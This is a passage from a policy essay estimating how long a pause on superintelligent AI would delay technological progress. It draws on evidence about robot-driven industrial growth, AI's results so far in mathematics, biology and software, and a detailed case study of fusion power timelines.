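The method assumes that industry could turn all of its output into more industry. Plants that now make cars or detergent would first need new equipment. Manufacturers also buy ore, electricity and transport from other industries, which would have to grow at the same rate, and the $5.4 trillion does not include their mines and power stations. Complex factories often take more than a year to build. Forethought replies that builders have finished very ambitious ones in less than a year when they really tried. But doubling all industry would require thousands of such projects at once, along with the mines and power lines that supply them. The first doubling seems at least as likely to take two or three years as one.

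A second method, which Forethought trusts less, starts from a single humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock, and twice as well as an average worker, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. But the builders would also need new factories, and building those in a hurry is expensive, so Forethought lengthens the estimate to between one and two years. It then cuts that to about a year, because AI would replace the people who now do the planning and design.

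Later doublings would probably come faster. According to the note, production in the economy as a whole has to double about three times before costs halve, and cheaper robots would mean faster growth. By its estimate, the growth rate would therefore double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Its upper limit is based on animals. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so in principle a machine with some kind of brain could multiply as quickly.

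Epoch AI considers comparisons of this kind weak evidence, since nobody knows whether robots would resemble fruit flies in the relevant way. It prefers another estimate by Binder, which is based on a design rather than an analogy. Binder designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build, and calculated that the system could double in weeks. The estimate covers only the energy supply, though, and assumes that the robots already exist.

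If industry doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. That growth would help most where research is short of equipment, as with the test reactors in the earlier example. It would help very little with studies in which doctors follow patients for ten years.

Industrial growth would also start later than the growth in intellectual work, because AI will probably learn to do office work before it can control robots well. Forethought warns that progress in some technologies may not speed up until industrial growth begins, because researchers would lack the facilities to run experiments. In those fields, progress might speed up much less in the first years after superintelligence than it eventually would.

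A pause need not delay this industrial growth for as long as the pause lasts. Directing human workers takes only good planning and advice, which expert-level AI could supply. It could also do much of the work of designing and controlling robots. The Plan A scenario includes such a boom, years before superintelligence arrives. If that happened, there would be far more factories and laboratories by the time the pause ended, so construction would hold superintelligence up less. A treaty that stopped AI well short of expert level would delay most of this growth until after the pause.

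### Nanotechnology within two years?

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, expects much faster change than any of these estimates imply. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, she argues that a vast population of superhuman AIs would invent technologies radically faster than people could. She writes that after a year or two they would probably develop something like molecular nanotechnology, or spacecraft that travel at close to the speed of light.

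Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI could soon far surpass human experts once it does all of AI research. But Cotra's conclusion also requires that enough such AIs could build the technology within a couple of years, which would be true only if a shortage of extremely capable workers were the main obstacle. Epoch AI argues that nobody can tell whether she is right without the missing estimates of difficulty.

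The other estimates show what it would take to develop molecular nanotechnology in two years. Suppose humans alone would need fifty years, a figure chosen only for illustration. Research would then have to go 25 times as fast. By Jones's rule with θ at −1, even an infinitely capable AI would have to take over or improve the tasks that use at least four-fifths of the research budget. If each round of experiments took a month, there would be time for 24 rounds. Robot-run industry might double only once or twice in that time, so the AIs would have to work mostly with existing laboratories and factories. If humans needed only ten years, a fivefold speed-up would be enough, and Amodei's tenfold would be more than enough.

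Epoch AI suggests starting with something easier to imagine than a superintelligence, such as a billion AIs that each match top human experts. This addresses the common objection that nobody can model a superintelligence. If those AIs could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. Otherwise, researchers would at least learn which obstacles a superintelligence would have to overcome. The same exercise would help estimate how much a pause that allowed expert-level AI would delay technology.

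Studies of this kind have succeeded before. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky correctly calculated that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough to leave the Earth, and that gunpowder could not. A rocket first reached space 41 years later, in 1944. Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before they were in use. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples and that including failures might make such studies look less reliable. It also accepts that they are better at showing what people could build with enough resources than at predicting when they will build it.

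## What has AI done for science and engineering so far?

Existing AI offers a partial test of these estimates. By late 2026 an AI model had written hundreds of mathematical proofs, each taking a few hours of computing. In a laboratory trial a year earlier, chatbots had given beginners only modest help. These results are mainly evidence about the AI that a pause might leave running.

### Mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking

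Mathematicians need no laboratory, so AI should speed up their work more than most scientists'. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released 722 manuscripts by a model not yet available to the public. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts cover 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family answers one problem, the model had some success with about 9% of the problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure and took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a premium version of the chatbot. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the results include a claimed answer to a question about operator algebras that has been open since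 the 1940s.

Nobody knows yet how many of the proofs are right. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. People still have to check that each Lean version states the intended problem and that nobody had solved it before. In 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found existing solutions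 in the literature.

How much human help the model had is also uncertain. OpenAI told reporters that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others replicate the results. He doubts the three-hour figure more than the proofs, which mathematicians can check no matter how they were produced.

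Checking these results will be slow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. The colleague thought the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Experts often take months or years to review a major result, so even in mathematics, work that took three hours of computing can take people far longer to check.

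### Research without a clear target

Most research questions lack a theorem's clear standard of success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, on two such questions. The questions came from machine-learning papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who had submitted the original papers then graded the agents' papers on the conference's six-point scale. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

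The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Most collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. The agents' first ideas resembled the human authors' early approaches, but they dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers found serious faults, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also failed, although that model spent its whole budget in just over two days.

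Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own preferred answers. Several of the organisers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Still, the marks were so low that bias probably explains little of the result. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

These projects ran entirely on computers, so slow physical experiments cannot explain the failure. The agents mainly lacked judgement about which ideas were worth testing properly, so their failure is not evidence against fast progress with a superintelligence.

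### An enzyme system that others had already studied

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* reported the first finding from the company's new biology laboratory. About 950 copies of Claude searched a DNA database for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found over 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 for closer study, work that Anthropic says would take an expert weeks or months. One copy noticed a row of short DNA repeats beside one of these genes and a gene for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the basis of today's gene editing. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but Anthropic believes nobody had recognised the rest of the system.

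Human scientists did all the laboratory work. Other scientists have yet to review the results, and nobody knows what the system does. To use invented figures, if an expert needed two months to find such a system and five years in the laboratory to turn it into a tool, cutting the search to a day would shorten the whole project by about 3%.

Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, questions whether Claude reached the finding by its own reasoning or partly from his group's work. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said that the group had shared its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched that research. Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek!* reports that the group had studied the system for four years without publishing and had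 regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published study describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its biologists had no access to records of that input.

Outsiders cannot settle that dispute, but the dates matter more for estimating how much a pause would delay technology. The Copenhagen group already knew about the system, so Claude's search made it public earlier only by the time the group would still have taken to publish. A Stanford team had also independently described a comparable but distinct system. Something similar may have happened in mathematics. OpenAI claimed in September to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion. Information Age reports that two mathematicians already working on it accuse the company of using their data and ideas, which OpenAI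 denies. When people are this close to a result, AI may bring it forward by much less than the hours of work it saves would suggest.

### AlphaFold and the laboratory bench

AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape, is the best-known example of AI in biology. Demis Hassabis, who led the work at Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Blekhman quotes him describing it as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". The billion years refers to the labour of working out every shape by hand, most of which people would never have done.

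Ryu argues in *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production* that AlphaFold sped up the design stage of research, but that slow laboratory tests and clinical trials limit the benefit to biology as a whole. This argument is plausible, but Ryu's formula does not support it. The formula multiplies the productivity of four stages, so a tenfold gain at one stage would raise the total tenfold however slow the others were. Slow stages limit the overall gain only if the times for the stages add up, as in Amdahl's law.

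Laboratory work also depends on manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment on how much AI advice helps with that. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to work, without human guidance, on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest also had the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

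Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), and they did so about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and a large one. They had expected far more people to finish, and with so few successes the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

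Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any chatbot, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. The chatbots also often recommended the wrong DNA sequences, and beginners cannot easily tell when a chatbot is wrong. Experienced biologists, or anyone using a later model, might have gained more. Still, the trial gives little support to Forethought's guess that manual workers would be twice as productive if AI directed them.

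### Seventeen times the code, 1.3 times the releases

In software, economists can track a gain from one stage of the work to the next. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised.

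| What developers produce | Multiple of the previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues found that coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. People still review the code and decide when to release it. The number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025 in the four large app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of them. Either the extra apps are poor or people have not found them yet. The study is not a randomised experiment, and it leaves out software that companies write for internal use.

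Demirer and colleagues also estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows, which gives a new value for the bottleneck in Jones's formula. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other. It equals 1/(1 − θ), so θ is −3. Jones used −1, a weaker bottleneck. With θ at −3, his rule for the speed-up changes from 1/u² to 1/u^(4/3). An AI that did everything people do in research, with equipment unchanged, would then make research 4.3 times as fast, rather than 9 times as fast. However, Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not carry over to other fields, and research may have different bottlenecks from software.

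Science as a whole shows even less change. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) examined papers up to 2025 on arXiv, an online research archive. The number of AI papers had more than quadrupled in recent years, but most other fields had sped up only slightly. Papers contained no more theorems or figures than before. Brand also had AI models review 4,800 proofs, and they found, if anything, more errors in those from 2025 than in earlier ones. Many mathematicians were therefore probably not using AI even to check their work. Paper counts don't measure importance well, and the data don't cover the models of 2026, but the findings suggest that scientists take years to make full use of a new tool.

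### Could AI make science slower?

Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who also helped run the test of AI agents, think AI could even slow scientific progress. Their argument in *Could AI slow science?* starts from the fact that the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while by most measures progress stayed flat or slowed. In one survey, scientists judged Nobel-winning discoveries from later decades about as important as those from earlier ones, even though funding and staff had increased vastly.

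They suspect that the sheer number of papers is partly to blame. When more is published than scientists can read, they fall back on work that is already famous and overlook new ideas. AI would make this worse by making papers easier to write. Narayanan and Kapoor compare producing more papers to adding lanes to a motorway when a toll booth is causing the queue.

They also expect more mistakes. Even before chatbots, errors in the use of machine learning had affected over 600 papers in 30 fields. Another risk is that AI could let scientists keep a wrong theory for longer, by improving predictions without explaining them. Astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' movements very accurately by adding more and more small circles to the orbits. Better predictions would never have led them to put the Sun there instead.

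If progress slowed because later discoveries are harder, extra research effort from AI should help. Narayanan and Kapoor accept increasing difficulty only as a partial explanation within fields, because new tools and new fields keep opening up easier problems. They also concede that every measure of progress is flawed. For example, one measure based on citations does not class AlphaFold as disruptive.

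The strongest reply came from a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, who objected that the essay is about AI much like the chatbots of July 2025, while the company leaders it criticises predict something very different. The reply mostly succeeds for superintelligence, which could read every paper, check the code behind it and look for a better theory. But under a strict pause, scientists would go on using AI close to today's for decades, and the essay's argument would still apply to them. Mathematicians who have hundreds of barely readable proofs to check already face the kind of flood that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

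### The pace of research during a pause

Nobody has measured *a*, the multiplier on the human pace of work during a pause. If a strict treaty froze AI near today's level, *a* might be about 1.3 in software, the field where AI has gone furthest, judging by software releases. Projects that need laboratories or building sites probably gain less, since Hong and colleagues found that AI helped only modestly with laboratory work and Brand found little acceleration in most fields. A reasonable guess for such projects is 1.1 to 1.3, before subtracting anything for the treaty's limits on chips and larger models.

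The figure could rise as scientists learn to use the tools. Suppose AI made all the compressible work 2.8 times as fast, matching the increase in commits. In the worked example, where that work is 60% of the project, *a* would be 1/(0.4 + 0.6/2.8), or about 1.6. The table gives the delay in years for the same example.

| Value of *a* | 2-year pause | 10-year pause | 50-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
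| 1.0 (no help from AI) | 1.1 | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| 1.3 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 1.6 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The record is a poor guide to *a* under Plan A, because expert-level AI should avoid the mistakes that undermined the two machine-learning papers. Slow steps such as growing cells would still keep *a* below 2.5 in the worked example, unless the permitted AI found ways to shorten them. The record also cannot confirm or refute the largest estimates for superintelligence, because no AI has yet run a laboratory or a construction project from start to finish.

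## How long would fusion power be delayed?

A fusion power plant would join light atomic nuclei, usually of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and turn the released heat into electricity. Nobody has built one. The basic physics is well established, and much of the remaining work is manufacture, construction and testing, which a superintelligence could shorten only a little. On plausible figures, a 10-year pause would delay the first plant by about three years. A 50-year pause would delay it no further, because engineers would finish it without a superintelligence long before the pause ended.

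### From hot fuel to electricity

Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse only when the fuel is extremely hot. The density, temperature and energy confinement time (how long the plasma keeps its heat) of the resulting plasma determine whether it releases more energy than it takes in. Multiplying the three gives the triple product, a common measure of progress. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) explains how these quantities determine the energy gain, a relation known as the Lawson criterion.

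A thin plasma can work if it keeps its heat for long enough. Density and confinement time vary by a factor of about ten billion between designs (Whyte, Lo and colleagues, 2026, *Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants*). Temperature can't be traded off in this way, and for deuterium and tritium in a magnetic machine it should be roughly 100 to 350 million °C. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) gives the example of MagLIF, an American experiment whose triple product (density times temperature times confinement time) looked high enough to break even, but whose plasma was far too cold, at about 30 million °C.

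Scientific gain (Q) is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put into the fuel. Only the National Ignition Facility in California, which fires lasers at a fuel capsule, has passed Q = 1. It reached 1.5 in December 2022 and 4.13 in April 2025. But its lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver about 2 to the target, so the record shot released about 3% as much energy as the lasers drew.

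Most proposed power plants would instead hold the plasma with magnets, often in a ring-shaped chamber called a tokamak. The Joint European Torus (JET) in England set the tokamak gain record in 1997, at close to two-thirds of breakeven. In 2023, JET released a record 69 megajoules in one experiment, at a gain of 0.37, but Wurzel and Hsu note that its operators were testing longer pulses rather than trying for a gain record.

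The next milestone after breakeven is a burning plasma, in which fusion supplies most of the heating. Neutrons carry away 80% of the energy from each deuterium–tritium reaction. The other 20% stays in the plasma, so fusion heats the plasma as much as the external heaters do at Q = 5, and twice as much at Q = 10.

A fusion reactor can reach Q = 10 and still use more electricity than it could generate. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, should release 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reports that ITER may need another 300 megawatts of electricity to run. ITER will generate no electricity because it has no turbines, but a power station that turned 40% of ITER's heat into electricity would generate only 200 megawatts.

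A commercial plant also has to make its own tritium, survive years of neutron damage and sell its output at a profit. The Massachusetts company Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is aiming for a Q of about 50 in ARC, the plant it plans to build.

### Announced dates and missed ones

ITER has fallen furthest behind schedule. Governments conceived the project in 1985 (Banks, 2024, *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*). Construction began in 2010, with first plasma due in 2018. In 2016 the project moved that date to 2025. *Press Conference Summary* (ITER Organization, 2024) gives a new schedule, with research starting in 2034 and deuterium–tritium operation in 2039.

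The nine-year slip overstates the loss, because the 2025 test would have been brief and of little scientific value, and the new date is for a more complete machine. Full magnetic energy has slipped by three years, to 2036, and tritium operation by four. Recent assembly has gone well. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that engineers installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor core in July, almost six months early. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that they installed the seventh in November and that the last two should follow by mid-2027.

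CFS expects to pass Q = 1 much sooner with SPARC, a smaller tokamak with stronger magnets. In 2021 it was aiming for 2025. It now plans to switch SPARC on in 2027 and connect ARC to the Virginia grid in the early 2030s (Khaleej Times, *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura*, 2026). Shankland's *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (2026) argues that the design should reach Q above 10, so SPARC could perform far below expectations and still break even. Reviewers mainly doubted the magnets, and CFS has now tested thirteen of the large ones. Shankland works for CFS, but the magnet tests are real evidence.

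Helion, a company in Washington State, has the earliest target date for fusion power but the weakest record. It plans to compress plasma in pulses and recover electricity directly through the magnets. In 2021 it expected its Polaris prototype to produce more electricity than it consumed as soon as 2024. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reports that the company has since replaced that goal with "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which Polaris could do while still consuming more than it produces. Helion has also withdrawn its prediction that Orion, its first power plant, will produce electricity by 2028. It now promises only "initial operations" that year, without defining the term, and an executive has ruled out reaching the full 50 megawatts by then.

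In February 2026 Helion announced that Polaris had achieved measurable deuterium–tritium fusion and a plasma at 150 million °C, according to OKDIARIO's *Hasta 175 millones de dólares para fabricar chips en casa*. The physicist Timothée Nicolas calculates that such a machine probably could not make up its energy losses, and told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude". Another physicist, Karl Lackner, doubts that the fuel's nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons around them, as the design requires. Helion replies that it recovers energy more efficiently than older estimates assume, and does so before the nuclei cool. Orion's date deserves little weight until Polaris produces net electricity.

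China is also moving quickly. Its EAST tokamak held a plasma for 1,066 seconds in January 2025, without tritium. Engineers in Hefei are assembling BEST, which should produce a burning plasma, and plan to finish it in 2027.

| Project | Milestone | Earlier date | Current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | First operation | 2018, then 2025 | 2034 |
| ITER | Deuterium–tritium operation | 2035 | 2039 |
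| SPARC | Q above 1 | 2025 | 2027 |
| Polaris | Net electricity | 2024 | None |
| Orion | First electricity | 2028 | Unclear (full power in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest) |

ITER's builders planned to take eight years from the start of construction to first operation, and now expect to take twenty-four, three times as long. In 2021, CFS aimed to reach its goal for SPARC in four years. If it succeeds in 2027, it will have taken six years, one and a half times as long as planned.

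### Plasma control and turbulence

AI has helped most with controlling the plasma. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center published results from TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. They trained a neural network in simulation, then used it to set the voltages of the tokamak's 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. The network held the plasma in a range of shapes and kept two separate plasmas in the chamber at once. Engineers would normally need to design a set of controllers by hand to do this.

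In 2024 a Princeton-led team used AI to avoid tearing instabilities in DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. These occur when magnetic field lines break and rejoin, which lets heat escape and can end the plasma abruptly. A model estimated the risk of an instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead, and a controller adjusted the heating beams and the plasma's shape to keep the risk low.

Google DeepMind has worked with CFS since 2025, using a fast plasma simulator called TORAX to search for good ways to run SPARC. SPARC has not started operating, so nobody can measure how much time this will save. World Nuclear News reports a modest example from 2026, in which Europe's ITER agency used AI to cross-check technicians' data in the factories that made ITER's vacuum vessel, the steel chamber around the plasma.

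Better simulation also helps engineers design a plant before they build it. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) presents five peer-reviewed papers as validation of ARC's physics. According to *Impact of energetic alpha particles on core turbulence* (2026), ARC is one of the first fusion plants whose designers have calculated turbulence from basic physics from the start. *Steady state, core, operational optimization of an ARC-like tokamak* (2026) still gives a wide range of predictions, from about 900 to 1,300 megawatts of fusion power, and the more detailed models generally predict less. International Business Times' *Hyundai Joins Bill Gates-Backed Fusion Startup Commonwealth Fusion Systems* puts the expected figure at 1,100 megawatts, enough for about 400 megawatts of net electricity. If ARC produced only 900 megawatts, its fusion power would be 18% lower than expected, and the electricity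 it could sell would probably fall by a larger percentage because its pumps and cooling systems would use about as much as before.

A superintelligence could probably run much better simulations, but the models would still need data that only SPARC, BEST or ITER can supply, because no magnetic machine has ever sustained a plasma that mostly heats itself. *Constraints on the magnetic field evolution in tokamak power plants* (2025) warns that ARC's design extrapolates from machines that never sustained such a plasma, and asks whether CFS should use SPARC to settle some control questions before finalizing ARC's design. Doing so would be safer, but construction would have to wait for the experiments.

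### Materials, fuel and construction

Neutrons from the plasma knock atoms out of place in the reactor's inner wall and gradually ruin it. Whyte and colleagues express the cost of this in lost operating time. If the wall can absorb X megawatt-years per square metre, and the plant sends p megawatts of fusion power through each square metre, the wall lasts X/p years. With r years to replace it, the plant runs for this fraction of the time:

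U = 1 / (1 + r × p/X)

If X is 10, p is 4 and r is half a year, which are invented but reasonable figures, the wall lasts two and a half years and the plant runs 83% of the time. An alloy that lasted twice as long would raise this to 91%. A superintelligence might find such an alloy in days, but proving that it lasted five years at full power would take five years, unless engineers had a more intense source of neutrons. Europe is building one in Spain for this purpose.

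Tritium is also scarce, and half of any stock decays in about twelve years. ARC would burn around 60 kilograms in a year at full power, while the world's civilian stock is roughly 25 to 30 kilograms, mostly from Canadian fission reactors. A plant must therefore surround its plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons strike it, and recover slightly more tritium than it burns. Nobody has run a complete system for this on a fusion machine. Superintelligence would speed up design and simulation, but engineers would still need to expose the system to neutrons for months to find leaks and measure how much tritium they recovered.

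Magnets are now mostly a manufacturing problem. CFS tested its first large prototype in 2021 and has since moved to production. For ARC, it has ordered 10,000 kilometres of superconducting tape, about twice as much as SPARC contains. Khaleej Times reports that deliveries could start within one to two years and that the Japanese supplier, Fujikura, is expanding its capacity. Helion depends on high-voltage switches and, according to OKDIARIO, says that only foreign manufacturers make them to its specification.

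The slowest task has been building the machine itself. Europe took 16 years to deliver its five sections of ITER's vacuum vessel, which required over two million hours of work and 750 kilometres of weld beads. A superintelligence could not speed up physical steps such as the cooling of a weld. But ITER Organization blames its delays partly on the pandemic and partly on faults in design and manufacturing, repairs and over-optimistic planning. A superintelligence could have prevented some of those mistakes, so part of the construction time could be cut.

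Licensing may take less time than for fission, because American regulators decided in 2023 to treat fusion machines more like particle accelerators than like nuclear reactors. They will still want test results for a new kind of plant, particularly on how it contains tritium.

### The delay to a first plant

Suppose CFS now expects to connect ARC to the grid in 2032, six years from 2026. If the work takes one and a half to three times as long, which is likely judging by the record, the plant opens between 2035 and 2044. A reasonable central human-pace date is 2040 (H = 14), and the early case is 2035 (H = 9). The late case is 2050 (H = 24), which allows for ARC failing and engineers needing a second design.

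In the central case, ten years of work remain when superintelligence arrives in 2030. Design and licensing might take two of those years, manufacture and construction five, and commissioning, testing and repairs three. If thinking takes up two-thirds of the first stage, a fifth of the second and a third of the last, compressible work makes up a third of the total (c = 1/3). These shares are judgements, though Duraisamy's guess for commercial aviation, another industry that tests and builds large machines, was similar, at 30%.

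The early case sets c at 0.2, because a plant could open in 2035 only if there were few scientific surprises. The late case sets it at 0.5, because failure would send engineers back to research. All the cases set k at 10. Raising k to 100 in the central case would lengthen the longest delay only from 3.0 years to 3.3.

As before, the delay is min(P, H − S) × (1 − f), in years.

| First grid-connected plant | 2-year pause | 10-year pause | 50-year pause |
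|---|---|---|---|
| Early case (2035) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Central case (2040) | 0.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Late case (2050) | 0.9 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Central case, research first | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Late case, research first | 1.8 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Central case, fixed work twice as fast | 1.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Without a pause, superintelligence would bring the central date forward from 2040 to 2037. The research-first rows are probably more accurate for a short pause, since engineers do most of their designing before they build. If CFS meets its own date of 2032, only two years of work will remain in 2030, and at this value of c, a pause of any length could delay the plant by at most about seven months.

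The table's last row assumes that superintelligence also halves construction and testing time, perhaps by using robots and running several test machines at once. This assumption doubles the longest estimated delay from a pause, so the estimate depends more on the speed of building and testing than on how fast a superintelligence could think.

AI tools still allowed during a pause would shorten these delays. If they made human engineers 1.2 times as fast, a 10-year pause would delay fusion by 1.3 years in the central case. If a strict treaty instead slowed engineers to nine-tenths of their usual pace, for instance by restricting large plasma simulations, the delay would be 3.7 years, or 4.1 years under a 50-year pause.

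Humans might also never build a working plant. Even a 5% chance of that would raise the average delay under a 50-year pause from three years to a little over five, assuming a superintelligence could build one.

### From one plant to a tenth of the world's electricity

One plant would make very little difference. A 400-megawatt ARC plant running 83% of the time would supply about 0.01% of the world's electricity, worth about $146 million a year at $50 a megawatt-hour.

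The world used about 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. Supplying a tenth of that would take around 1,100 fusion plants of ARC's size. If the first opened in 2040 and the number doubled every three years, fusion would reach that share around 2070. Fission took a similar time, about thirty years from its first grid connection in 1954 to a tenth of world supply. Fusion could easily take longer, since sustaining that growth rate for three decades would be exceptional for large power stations.

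Most of those thirty years would be spent on manufacturing and construction, so c might be 0.2. Adding this stage to the central case for the first plant gives the delay, in years, in fusion reaching a tenth of the world's supply.

| A tenth of world electricity | 2-year pause | 10-year pause | 50-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence speeds up only the thinking | 0.6 | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| It also makes the fixed work go twice as fast | 1.3 | 6.3 | 23.7 |

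A 50-year pause now delays much more fusion power than a 10-year one, because it lasts through the industry's whole expansion. The largest figure comes from comparing superintelligence with humans who build at today's pace. If expert-level AI ran a construction boom during the pause, as envisaged in Plan A, much of that difference would disappear.

### What if other clean energy is cheap?

A delay in fusion matters only if fusion would have been better than the power sources people used instead. Solar is already cheap, with electricity from new large solar farms costing an average of about $43 a megawatt-hour in 2024, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. Batteries add to that cost but have also become much cheaper. Fission already supplies steady power without carbon emissions. In September 2026 the United States issued its first construction permit for a BWRX-300, a small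 modular reactor, according to World Nuclear News.

Competition from cheap energy sources also makes fusion harder to finance. Whyte and colleagues calculate a plant's income per square metre of reactor wall from the price of energy, the power through the wall, the time the plant runs and the share of fusion power it can sell. With the earlier wall figures and ARC's expected output, each square metre would earn about $0.53 million a year at a net price of $50 a megawatt-hour, or $1.06 million at $100. That income would have to cover loan repayments, replacement parts and fixed running costs. If solar and storage pushed prices down, a working plant might never pay for itself, in which case a delay would do little harm.

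If fusion did succeed and supplied a tenth of today's electricity for $10 a megawatt-hour less than the alternatives, it would save $31 billion a year, under 0.03% of world output. A three-year delay would then cost about $93 billion in total, before any discount for the savings being decades away. If fusion were $30 a megawatt-hour cheaper, the delay would cost three times as much, which is still small relative to the world economy.

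Fusion would be worth more where the alternatives work badly. Whyte and colleagues, most of whom work for an energy investment firm, point to the need for carbon-free power available on demand from a compact site, including for AI data centres. Northern countries get little sun in winter, and storing summer electricity for months is far more expensive than storing it overnight. Public opposition could also keep fission out of places where people would accept fusion. If fusion supplied a tenth of the world's electricity, replacing coal that nothing else could replace, it would avoid about 3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 8% of today's fossil fuel emissions.

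By 2070, though, solar, storage and fission will have had more than forty years to replace that coal. Superintelligence would improve them too. If robots could build solar equipment that generated, within weeks, as much energy as it took to make, as Binder calculates, solar could expand much faster than fusion, which requires welding large vacuum vessels and breeding its own fuel. Faster construction by a superintelligence could therefore bring fusion sooner but might also make it less necessary.

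## How long would nanotechnology be delayed?

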